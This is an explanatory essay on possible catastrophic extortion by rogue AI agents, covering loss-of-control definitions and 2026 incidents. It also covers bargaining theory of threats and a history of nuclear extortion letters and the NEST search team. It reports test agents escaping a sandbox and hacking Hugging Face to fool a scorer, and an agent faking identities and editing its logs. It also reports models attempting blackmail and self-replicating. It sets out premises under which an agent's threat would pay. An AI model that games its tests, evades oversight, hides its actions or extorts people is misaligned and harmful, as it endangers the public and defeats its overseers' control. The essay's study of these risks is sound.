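# Catastrophic threats as extortion by autonomous AI agents

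## What catastrophic extortion by an AI agent means

Catastrophic extortion by an AI agent would be a threat by an AI system, acting on its own, to cause mass harm unless someone pays it or leaves it alone. The harm might be a disease outbreak or a long power failure. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can run commands, send messages, open accounts, and work for days without anyone approving each step. Most of the evidence on threats of this kind comes from cases involving humans, such as people who claimed to have a nuclear device and gangs that lock hospitals' files for money. It is unsettled whether an AI agent would ever have good reason to make such a threat, and how a government should respond if one did.

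An invented case helps define the terms. The emergency office of a mid-sized country receives a message from an AI agent running on rented computers in several other countries. The company that started the agent lost control of it some weeks ago. Police and cloud providers have been closing the agent's accounts since then, but it keeps opening new ones. The agent claims it can cause mass deaths and says it will hold off if the government sends it money or gets the police and providers to stop closing its accounts.

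### Terms and their edges

The agent in this case is a *rogue agent*, meaning that it acts outside the control of its developer or operator and nobody can readily switch it off. The press uses the term more loosely. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent that probed protected systems of a mapping service while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found the fleet, roughly defines rogue behavior as an agent acting outside the bounds of its task. The zoo agents fit that definition but not the stricter one, since Tencent could presumably have stopped them once it knew.

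The stricter meaning is closer to what officials call loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel describes this as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed grading cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their mildest grade, "deviation," covers events that are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Persistence matters a good deal for extortion because an agent has little bargaining power if its operator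 can switch it off within hours.

A *takedown* is the effort to find a rogue agent's copies, accounts and computers and shut them down. A provider that closes an account over an unpaid bill, without knowing what was running there, harms the agent but is not taking part in a takedown. This distinction matters when an agent demands that a takedown end, because no government can promise that every provider will keep serving a customer who does not pay.

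*Extortion* means demanding something by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. Suppose an AI agent runs a hospital's booking system and tells the emergency office that shutting the agent down would leave patients without appointments. This is a useful warning if it only describes what would happen, but the same words are extortion if the agent rigged the system to collapse without it to gain leverage over the hospital.

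*Blackmail* is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of damaging information, and AI models have already attempted it in laboratory tests. A threat to publish a dangerous technical secret is a borderline case. The threatened act is a release of information, as in blackmail, but the victims would be strangers harmed by people who used that information, and the emergency office would have to treat it as a threat of mass deaths. *Ransom* is payment to end or reverse a harm that has already begun, such as a kidnapping or the encryption of files. If an agent cut the power to one district and threatened to do the same to the rest of the country, a payment would be partly ransom, to restore power to the district, and partly a response to extortion, to prevent the wider outage.

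The demand for money is *compellence*, a threat meant to make the target do something. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep the target from doing something, such as attempting a takedown. The agent's other demand, that the police stop the takedown, falls in between. The agent wants to be left alone, which is usually the aim of deterrence, but because the takedown is under way, the police would have to visibly stop, as they would under compellence. If the agent had written before anyone was looking for it, the government could have complied by doing nothing and would never have had to admit that it received a threat.

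A *hoax* is a threat whose maker lacks the means to carry it out. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with full confidence, so an agent might sincerely claim a capability it does not have. Its threat would still be a hoax, because the definition depends only on whether the agent has the means. The term *bluff* is broader and covers both hoaxes and threats that the maker could carry out but would not.

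### Uncontrolled agents in late 2026

AI agents have acted without authorization on real systems. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was running security tests on several of its models, with safeguards reduced, in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. It had not enabled most of the agents to communicate with one another. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks before. Agents stuck on such tasks found an unauthorized way to leave each other messages, then a way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and broke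 into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to them to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked in order to fool it. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

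People disagree about how to describe this. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed." Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI set the test that the agents were trying to pass, but the agents came up with the plan to break into another company.

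The agents met only half of the definition of a rogue agent. They acted outside OpenAI's control for days, and its monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's machines. But they depended on runs that OpenAI had launched and could end. Wijk and colleagues found that many of those runs were over by the morning of July 12, including those of every central attack coordinator they identified. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests once it saw what was happening. The episode would probably rank as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

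Other incidents that summer were similar in this respect. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* compared those known by August and found that all had occurred during tests of hacking ability, and that only the Hugging Face agents had broken out of an enclosure. In the other cases, evaluators had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. In a British government test, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone raised the alarm. People took at least several days to notice each incident, and weeks or months to notice some of them. An agent could send many threatening letters in that time without escaping.

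The agent in the invented case has gone further, since it survives while people hunt it. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides this into four abilities. An agent must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install copies on new computers, get the money or computing power to run them, and keep its access while evading human control. Models at the time could do many of the component tasks but failed at some essential ones. They have improved quickly since then. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in one series of tests, the rate of complete self-replication rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's most advanced models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

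Spreading through a test network falls short of surviving on the internet, as experiments that Anthropic published on October 12, 2026 illustrate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread a working AI model across all eight machines of a simplified network in four of five trials, and across seven machines in the other. But the network had been deliberately left open to intrusion, and GLM-5.2 installed a far smaller model because the machines could not hold GLM-5.2 itself. Models small enough for cheap household devices could not complete the sequence of steps on their own.

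Anthropic projects that small models could close this gap by the end of 2026. It also warns that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off," according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Outside experts interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* broadly agree with the direction but dispute the details. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates models, would have put the time to worry at about the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms for two decades, expects self-replicating models but considers their form and consequences an open question.

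Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), written the same month, classes breaking in and breaking out as having happened and full escape as hypothetical. News searches covering October and November 2026 turn up no confirmed case of an established population of rogue agents, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Loosely organized hobbyists revealed the zoo agents before Tencent spoke about them, and the hobbyists suspect that other fleets are running undiscovered. An agent trying to escape a takedown would have more reason than the zoo agents to stay out of the news.

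### The argument in six premises

So the invented letter has no confirmed real sender yet. The reasoning that would lead an agent to write it can still be set down and tested. It has six premises:

1. The agent wants something that others can give.
2. The target believes that the agent may be able to do the harm.
3. The target believes that the agent would do it if refused.
4. The target believes that the agent would refrain if satisfied.
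5. What the agent demands can be delivered and kept.
6. Threatening beats the agent's quieter options.

In premise 1, an agent "wants" a result if its behavior aims at that result, whether or not it has feelings. The agent doesn't need to have set the goal itself, so the premise is consistent with the skeptics' point that agents have been pursuing goals set by humans. The July agents wanted a passing score, which people at OpenAI could give them. An agent with an ordinary commercial task could want money or computing power to continue it, and almost any task goes better if nobody shuts the agent down.

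Premises 2 and 3 together make up *credibility*. The emergency office might accept one without the other, believing that the agent has the means but doubting that it would use them once refusal had left it nothing to gain. Premise 4 is *assurance*, which people tend to forget when they picture extortion. A government that expects the deaths to follow either way has no reason to comply. Bargaining theory represents credibility and assurance with two probabilities, one of harm after refusal and one of harm after compliance. Assurance may be harder for an agent with many copies than for a single kidnapper. The July agents disrupted each other's work, and one group complained on the message board that another had ignored its requests to pause. If copies of a rogue agent behaved like that, the government would learn little about the rest from one copy's promise.

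Premise 5 concerns the delivery of what the agent demands. Banks and exchanges can freeze money after the government has sent it. An end to the takedown is even harder to deliver, because the emergency office can call off its own police but cannot bind other states or private companies, and it may later reverse its decision.

Premise 6 compares the threat with the agent's other options, such as hiding, earning money or stealing what it needs. A threatening letter to a government reveals that the agent exists and gives more people a reason to hunt it. The July agents chose stealth, searching other people's systems for how the scorer worked and researching ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

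If one of the premises is false, an agent that reasons well would not expect to gain from the threat. An agent might still make the threat, because agents can misjudge their situation. The July agents had found the right answers to most of their tasks early on, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. An agent could misjudge a government just as badly, and the government would still have to deal with the threat.

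None of the premises requires the agent to have a weapon. Premises 2 to 4 are about what the emergency office believes, and a bluff works if the office holds those beliefs. The agent can send the same message to fifty governments in the hope that one of them pays, and so could a person posing as a rogue agent. Proof that no AI agent can yet cause mass deaths would therefore not stop such messages from arriving, and it would help the recipients only if they knew of it and trusted it.

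## The bargaining theory of extortion

The emergency office has to answer the agent's letter before it knows whether the agent can do what it claims. In bargaining theory, the office therefore works out what each answer would cost on average. The threatened harm, *H*, has to be measured in money so that the office can compare it with a payment, which means that someone must put a price on deaths. The harm has probability *q* of happening if the office refuses and *r* if it complies. Complying also has a cost, *D*, which covers the payment and its consequences, including later demands.

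Refusing then costs *qH* on average. Complying costs *D + rH*, since the office pays and still bears some risk. Complying is the cheaper of the two only when

*(q − r)H > D*

The left side is the expected harm that compliance removes. If the agent offers no assurance, *r* equals *q* and the left side is zero, however terrible the threat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, made the same point about deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a threat of massive destruction may work only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare an enemy who complies.

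### The target's choice in numbers

Suppose the agent threatens $10 billion of harm and asks for $2 million. The office puts the probability of harm at 0.1% if it refuses and 0.05% if it pays. On average, refusing costs $10 million and paying costs $7 million, which is the $2 million payment plus $5 million of expected harm. On these numbers the office should pay, although it is 99.9% sure that nothing would happen if it refused.

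The answer changes if others learn that the office paid. If paying invites four more such demands and the office meets them all, *D* rises to $10 million and the total to $15 million, which makes paying the worst choice. That total excludes any new harm that might be threatened in the later demands.

The office can also search for the threatener, at a cost of *S*. The search lowers *q* if it shuts down enough of the agent's copies or protects enough of its potential targets. If a $1 million search lowers *q* to 0.02%, refusing then costs $2 million on average, or $3 million including the search.

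| Choice | Spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Pay, with no further demands | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Pay, with four further demands | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Search, then refuse | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |

Paying after such a search would gain nothing, because the payment alone would cost as much as the remaining risk. A search costing less than $5 million would be better than even a single payment. But these figures hold only if searching does not provoke the agent. In the invented case, the agent wants the police to stop closing its accounts, so searching for its copies would itself be a refusal, and *q* might rise before it falls.

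Refusing and complying have equal expected losses when *q = r + D/H*, or 0.07% for the single payment. The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this kind of break-even probability the *critical risk* in lectures he gave in Boston in 1959. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which draws on one of those lectures, applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. There the threshold is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting.

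The lecture on threats appeared in print as Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). One of its examples, which Slate (2013) retells, is a bank robbery in December 1958. An old woman put a glass of colorless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless she got what she wanted. The teller could hardly distinguish acid from water by sight. But refusing meant risking an injury to the face, while complying would lose only the bank's money, so the teller's critical risk was tiny. An official who has to answer a catastrophic threat may be in a similar position, since any payment would come from the treasury, but the official would be blamed for the deaths.

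### Why carry out a threat after a refusal?

To estimate *q*, the office has to consider what the agent would gain by doing the harm after the office refused. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to make extortion less feasible, models the simplest case as a game with three moves. First, the threatener decides how much harm to threaten, if any. Then the target gives in or refuses. Finally, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

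By the third move, the threatener can no longer gain anything from this target by causing the harm. Doing so would use up resources and give everyone more reason to hunt the threatener. A threatener that cares only about this one deal would therefore not carry out the threat. A target that sees this will refuse, and a threatener that foresees the refusal will not make the threat.

Schelling defines a threat as an act that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time comes, which makes threats hard to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, he explains that some threats are harder to make believable than others. A state hardly needs to say that it would fight for its own territory, but it has to work to convince others that it would accept heavy losses to fight abroad. An AI agent that threatens a country where it has nothing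 to defend is making the harder kind of threat.

Schelling's solution is for the threatener to commit itself in advance, so that it will have to carry out the threat or will want to. A person can stake a reputation on the threat, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out. Similarly, a driver who is going too fast to stop leaves the other driver the last chance to prevent a crash. The drivers will still collide if the other driver notices too late or if both commit themselves at once.

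Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they forfeit if they back down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg thinks Hitler appeared irrational because he actually was.

Several of these methods of making a threat credible seem weak when the threat is mass harm. A reputation for carrying out threats is valuable only if the threatener expects to make more of them and future targets can recognize it. A forfeit works only if someone can collect it, which is difficult when the threatener is a fugitive. Whether an AI agent could credibly bind itself through its own code depends on what outsiders can check. An irrational agent needs none of these arrangements to be credible, so the emergency office might worry more about an erratic agent than a calculating one.

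Schelling stresses that most of the target's countermoves have to come before the threatener commits itself. Ignoring the threat after that only brings on the harm. The threatener has no reason to commit itself if the target is visibly unable to pay or if no message can reach them. Schelling suggests a law under which the police would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that nobody could raise a ransom, but admits that it may be impractical.

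If the emergency office refuses to pay, it may still have good reason to keep talking. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer that it not be carried out, and the threatener's only remaining reason to act is its commitment to do so. The target can help by offering an interpretation of the threat under which backing down would not break that commitment.

### Threats that leave something to chance

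A threatener who says that it *may* act usually reveals that it still has a choice, and the target can guess how it will choose. Schelling describes an exception where the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. For example, if one person in a rowboat says "row, or I'll tip us both out," the other won't believe it, but if the first person starts rocking the boat, it could tip over even if neither of them intends it to.

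His algebra shows how small the risk can be. For a target that expects no harm after complying, the risk must exceed *D/H*, the critical risk with *r* set to zero. That is 0.02% for a $2 million demand backed by $10 billion of harm. The risk also has an upper limit, because the threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as a lost message or a misjudged target. If *P* is the probability of such a failure, and *Y* is what the threatener would lose by doing the harm, as a multiple of what it hopes to gain, the threat is worth making only if the risk stays below *(1 − P)/(PY)*.

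Suppose half of all such threats fail, and the agent's loss from doing the harm would be a thousand times what it hopes to gain. The upper limit on the risk is then 0.1%. A threat of certain harm would be far too risky for this agent, but a threat that carries a risk between 0.02% and 0.1% would be worth making.

This makes chance look well suited to catastrophic extortion, but the risk has to be real, and the catastrophe may happen before the target can comply. Schelling imagines a driver who tries to disarm a hitchhiker by speeding. Speeding is dangerous as soon as it starts, so the car may crash before the hitchhiker has thrown the gun away. For the emergency office, this kind of risk belongs in *r* as well as *q*. If half of a 0.1% risk falls in the time it takes to comply, *r* is 0.05%, as in the worked example. An agent that cannot control its own copies has the same problem. Because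 the copies might do anything, its threat is believable, but its promise gives the target little assurance.

Demands that the target stop something, such as a takedown, raise a further difficulty for an agent that threatens harm it can't stop. Schelling notes that a threat meant to compel often takes the form of a punishment that continues until the target acts. For example, landlords dislodge tenants more easily by cutting off the utilities than by threatening eviction. Harm that comes in small steps also lets the threatener show early on that it will carry out the threat, and lets each side test the other's word with little at stake. A power failure can be local at first, and the attacker may be able to end it. Nobody can call back an outbreak, so an agent that threatened one would have to rely much more on words.

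### Selten's kidnapper and the vow not to bargain

In *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), the German economist Reinhard Selten modeled a threat that would be irrational to carry out. A kidnapper demands a ransom, and the hostage's family makes an offer. The kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage, and the police may or may not catch the kidnapper. Killing the hostage brings the kidnapper no benefit, so a rational kidnapper would always take what the family offered. The family, knowing this, would offer nothing.

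Selten therefore adds a chance that the kidnapper kills in anger. The chance is zero if the family meets the demand in full, and it rises in proportion to the shortfall, up to a maximum *a* if the family offers nothing. Let *L* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, in money, and *k* the probability that the police catch the kidnapper, in which case the family gets a ransom back. Working backwards from the last move, the kidnapper's best demand is

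*a/(1 + a) × L/(1 − k)*

The family pays this amount in full and the hostage goes free. If the kidnapper demands more, the family offers less than that, and the kidnapper ends up with less money and a greater risk of killing the hostage.

If the hostage's death would be a $10 million loss to the family, the kidnapper has a 25% chance of killing in anger after a zero offer, and the chance of capture is 20%, the kidnapper demands $2.5 million. If the chance of killing in anger is only 1%, the demand falls to about $124,000, and if it is zero, the kidnapper can get nothing. A greater chance of capture deters kidnapping through the punishment. It doesn't lower the kidnapper's average takings, because the family will pay more if it is more likely to get the money back.

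In Selten's kidnapping game, the family knows that the kidnapper has the hostage, while the emergency office doesn't know whether the agent has the means to carry out its threat. The game also assumes that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether or not the hostage dies, which would probably not be true after a mass attack. The family bargains only once, but a government has to consider future extortionists, which is the usual reason for vowing never to bargain.

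Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself to a vow never to concede to hostage-takers. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, given their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions. The government learns how much it would lose by refusing their demands only after hostages are seized. If the hostages are valuable enough, it will regret its vow, and terrorists who foresee this have a reason to attack anyway.

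Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list what a government's vow never to concede needs to work. The terrorists must believe the vow, and the government must know in advance what it could lose by refusing. Protection must be good enough to defeat any attempt, and the terrorists must gain nothing except through concessions. In practice, a group may also want publicity or martyrdom, which it can gain without concessions. Governments have also broken such vows. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was ready to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974.

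The vow seems even weaker against threats sent by letter. Hostage-takers risk their lives and may fail to get in, whereas spending on protection does little to stop a message from arriving. If a letter cost $100 to send and demanded $2 million, the sender would profit on average as long as the chance of payment was above one in 20,000. This calculation ignores the downside of revealing oneself, which is real for a rogue agent and smaller for a hoaxer who is hard to trace.

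The vow not to pay is also harder to keep when the threatened harm is larger. In the worked example, a government that breaks the vow saves $3 million today but then faces $8 million of further demands, so it has reason to keep it. If the same probabilities applied to $100 billion of harm, paying would remove $50 million of expected harm for $10 million in payments, and the vow would be expensive to keep. Lapan and Sandler propose binding the government to its vow, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking it. Evidence from kidnapping and ransomware can help show how no-payment policies have worked in practice.

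### Larger harms and smaller probabilities

Under the inequality, whoever makes the largest threat seems to have the advantage. With a demand of $2 million and no risk after payment, the critical risk is one in 5,000 for $10 billion of harm and one in 500,000 for $1 trillion. No intelligence service can tell a probability of one in 500,000 from zero. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large to work only if its size makes it less credible, since a successful threat never has to be carried out.

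The size of a catastrophic threat may well make it less credible. Fewer agents can do $1 trillion of damage than $10 billion. Carrying out the larger attack would also bring a far more intense hunt for the agent, and might destroy the computers, markets and people it depends on. Schelling rejects the idea that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, because a threatener who is bound to act will do so whichever side is hurt more. But the more an attack would hurt the threatener, the stronger the proof of commitment a sensible target will want.

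Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the two probabilities fall as *H* grows. If the threatened harm is a hundred times larger but a hundred times less likely, both with and without payment, the target has exactly as much reason to pay. If it is a thousand times less likely, paying reduces the expected harm by $500,000 instead of $5 million, so the $2 million demand is no longer worth meeting.

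Some risk may remain however large the threat, because an agent could misjudge its own interests, lose control of its copies, or be bent on destruction. This remaining risk makes very large threats hard to dismiss, but it is a poor reason to pay, because payment can only remove the risk that depends on whether the target pays. An agent that causes a disaster by accident or out of malice may do so whether or not it is paid, so much of the remaining risk also belongs in *r*.

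### What hoaxers do to belief

Anyone can claim to be a rogue agent, so the office's estimate of *q* depends on who else is sending letters. Suppose governments receive 100 indistinguishable letters, one of them from a sender able to do $10 billion of harm. The probability that this sender would cause that harm is 10% if refused and 5% if paid. For any one letter, *q* is then 0.1% and *r* is 0.05%, as in the worked example.

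Now hoaxers send another 900 letters. The two probabilities fall to 0.01% and 0.005%, and paying would reduce expected harm by only $500,000. The recipient should now refuse every letter, including the real one. Hoaxers therefore make it less likely that any sender gets paid, including the one who has the means. The danger has not shrunk, since a refused sender with the means still has a 10% chance of causing the disaster.

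A flood of hoaxes also makes investigation harder to justify. Suppose an inquiry costs $1 million and shows for certain whether a sender has the means to cause the harm, but does nothing to stop it. With 100 letters, investigating each one and paying only the real threatener costs about $6 million a letter on average, against $7 million for paying without investigating. With 1,000 letters, investigating costs about $1.5 million a letter, while refusing to pay costs $1 million. The office would then do better to ignore them all, unless it could investigate more cheaply, for example at $100,000 per inquiry. Officials have faced this sorting problem with real nuclear threats since the 1970s.

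A sender that can carry out its threat can try to show this by doing something that a hoaxer lacks the resources to do. Sandler and Arce describe a model of this that Lapan and Sandler published in 1993. In the model, a government that does not know a terrorist group's strength infers it from the first attacks, and gives in if they exceed a certain level. A weak group can spend most of its resources at the start to look strong, so the government sometimes gives in to a weak group by mistake. Good intelligence is valuable because it makes such mistakes rarer.

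Proving a threat can also hurt the threatener. Schelling points out that evidence of a capability can help the other side prepare a defense against it. A rogue agent's demonstration might likewise expose copies or accounts that defenders could then shut down. But if the agent offers no proof, its target can't distinguish its threat from the other unproven threats it receives.

### Do targets reason by expected value?

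The main objection to this theory is that people who face a threat don't multiply probabilities by costs. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, showed that people can depart from this rule systematically. In his best-known example, explained in Crooked Timber's *Daniel Ellsberg has died*, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both choices. Ellsberg found that when information is poor, many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate.

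A catastrophic threat from an unknown agent is highly ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion gives no general reason to expect payment, however, because officials may be pessimistic about what happens after they pay as well as about what happens if they refuse. If the office doubles both of its probabilities, the expected harm that payment removes doubles to $10 million. If it adds the same amount to each, the figure stays at $5 million. If it mainly distrusts the agent's promise and treats *r* as equal to *q*, payment removes no expected harm. The inequality still works if the office uses these pessimistic probabilities instead of its best estimates. Officials who want to influence the decision should therefore ask about *r* as closely as about *q*.

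Other targets refuse on principle or because the law forbids payment, regardless of what they stand to lose. If the threatener knows this, the threat has no purpose. Schelling observes that small children and fanatics can be immune to threats for similar reasons, and he counts genuine obstinacy among a target's best defenses. He also warns that assuming rational behavior may give either a good approximation of reality or a caricature.

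A more serious worry is that a government could follow the rule too faithfully. If it set *q* without regard to the size of the threat, anyone could make paying look worthwhile by claiming a larger harm. The government should therefore give an unsupported claim of $10 trillion less belief than one of $10 billion. It should also count in *D* all the later demands it would pay, because a government known to pay whenever the figures in a single letter justify it will get more letters.

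## Nuclear extortion threats since 1970 and the official response

American officials have had to judge whether nuclear threats are real since October 1970, when someone threatened to blow up Orlando, Florida. They have received hundreds more since. No public account describes anyone who made these threats as having a nuclear bomb, although one extortionist had stolen uranium. Another extortionist, who made no nuclear threat, built a conventional bomb that wrecked a casino.

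### Orlando and Boston

The Orlando extortionist wanted $1 million and safe passage out of the country. The police asked for evidence of the bomb and received a drawing. An armament officer at a nearby Air Force base thought the design looked workable, according to *Who you gonna call?* (Oman, 2014), a history thesis that draws on Jeffrey Richelson's book about the government's nuclear search team. The police left the money at a vacant house and tracked down a 14-year-old boy, who confessed. A judge placed him under the supervision of two scientists, hoping they would steer his talents elsewhere.

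According to an article by Cameron Reed, based on a 2012 talk to the American Physical Society, the police traced the boy through the return address on the note with the drawing. The address was an abandoned house. Neighbors said that a boy mowed the lawn there, and his handwriting matched the note. Reed describes the supposed weapon as a fission bomb, while Oman describes it as a hydrogen bomb, which would be much harder to build. In both accounts, someone with apparent expertise examined the drawing and found it plausible. But the drawing was evidence only of what the boy knew about bombs, and he had nothing to build one with.

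The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons program, had no procedure for handling such threats. Four more arrived before the spring of 1974. One concerned Manhattan, and in another the writer threatened the whole country with seven atom bombs. In May 1974, the FBI received a letter whose writer threatened to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless paid $200,000. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, a collection of declassified documents, mentions no evidence of a bomb beyond the letter.

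The FBI left $200,000 in counterfeit bills at the place the extortionist had chosen, but nobody came for them. Meanwhile William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had helped look for a lost US nuclear weapon in Spain, assembled a search team. According to two Energy Department officials writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and the team had no power drills to mount radiation detectors in its rented vans. Oman writes that the threat was over before the scientists could start searching.

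Accounts differ on what President Gerald Ford did about this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*, he created a permanent search team by executive order in 1974. The officials in the Bulletin write only that the failures appalled him and that he initiated the team's creation. Ford did not become president until August, after the letter arrived. The founding document in Richelson's collection is a memo of November 18, 1974, in which General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission made the commission's Nevada office responsible for finding stolen nuclear weapons and responding to nuclear threats. Ford may have pushed for this, but the collection includes no order from him. The six months between the letter and the memo may explain why some accounts place the Boston threat in late 1974.

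### The Nuclear Emergency Search Team

The Nevada office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST. Its members kept their regular jobs, many at the weapons laboratories, and trained to leave at short notice. In a domestic case the FBI leads the investigation and NEST supplies the scientists and detectors. Richelson dates the team to 1974 and Reed to November 1975, when it absorbed an earlier project at the Livermore weapons laboratory that had equipped a van to look for radiation. The government did not publicly acknowledge the team until 1977.

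Two of the early threats came in 1975. In one, an extortionist demanded $30 million for not setting off a bomb in New York City and enclosed a drawing that impressed the government's scientists. The FBI left a dummy ransom, but nobody collected it, and the extortionist never wrote again.

In November, the president of the Union Oil Company of California received a letter signed "Fision." The writer claimed to have hidden a 20-kiloton bomb, somewhat more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima, on one of the company's properties. About 40 NEST members searched around Los Angeles for three days, with some of their detectors concealed in briefcases. At one point they thought they had found something, but the radiation came from a natural source. When a man picked up the ransom, the FBI followed his car, and a court later convicted him of attempted extortion. Oman, who cites the letter,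 puts the demand at $1 million, but the Los Angeles Times puts it at $100,000.

By 1996 NEST had grown large enough to send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to one site, according to Richelson. But it would still struggle to find a bomb without a good idea of where to look. The Los Angeles Times reported that an international task force believed NEST would face "a virtually impossible task" if a nuclear weapon was well hidden in a city.

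A search that finds nothing may leave officials almost as worried as before. After the attacks of September 2001, a CIA source reported that terrorists might have a nuclear weapon bound for New York. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, FBI and NEST teams searched a list of locations that grew to more than 900, and started again each time they reached the end. They never got a worrying reading, but the operation lasted almost four years. This case involved no extortion demand. A government facing a demand with a deadline would have had to respond long before such a search could reassure it.

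### Assessing the credibility of a letter

NEST could not search a city for every letter, so officials needed a way to choose which letters to act on. In 1977 the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, funded a project to assess the credibility of nuclear threats. It brought together specialists from Livermore, Los Alamos, the Syracuse Research Corporation and Rand, a policy research institute, according to an official report posted by The Black Vault (2016), a website for declassified documents. Reed writes that Fred Jessen of Livermore formed a standing program in 1978, because mobilizing for every threat would have wasted a lot of money.

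The assessors make a technical judgment about whether the claimed device or attack is feasible, an operational judgment about whether the plan is practical, and a behavioral judgment about the threatener's resolve. Two teams always assess the threat so that they can check each other's conclusions. Officials then receive advice on whether to deploy people and equipment.

Together these judgments cover the means and the will to carry out the threat, which make it credible, but not assurance, which is whether the extortionist can be trusted to hold back if paid. This omission makes sense for a program that advises on sending a search team, because a team may be worth sending either way. An office seriously considering payment would also need to judge assurance, and the published descriptions of the program offer no method for doing so.

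Part of the technical work is to find out where the writer's knowledge comes from. *Nuclear Ninjas*, a January 1996 Time article about NEST, reported that Livermore had a computer holding thousands of pages of public writing about nuclear weapons, from scientific articles to passages from spy novels. Assessors could use it to check quickly whether an extortionist had copied a threat from a thriller. This can expose an ignorant hoaxer, but a knowledgeable one might write an original and accurate letter without having any uranium. The drawings in the Orlando and New York cases had already shown that an impressive document is weak evidence that its writer has a bomb.

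The program also studied how threats were worded. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, examined letters for signs of who had written them and how serious the writers were. His work could help the police find a suspect even when it did not settle whether the threat was real. Both the computer check and Miron's analysis depend on a letter reflecting its sender's own knowledge and habits, which it may not do if a language model wrote it.

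### The uranium theft at Wilmington, 1979

On January 29, 1979, the manager of a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a sample of uranium powder at his office door. The writer claimed to have two containers of the powder, weighing about 145 pounds in total, and gave their serial numbers. He demanded $100,000 in cash by February 1, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979).

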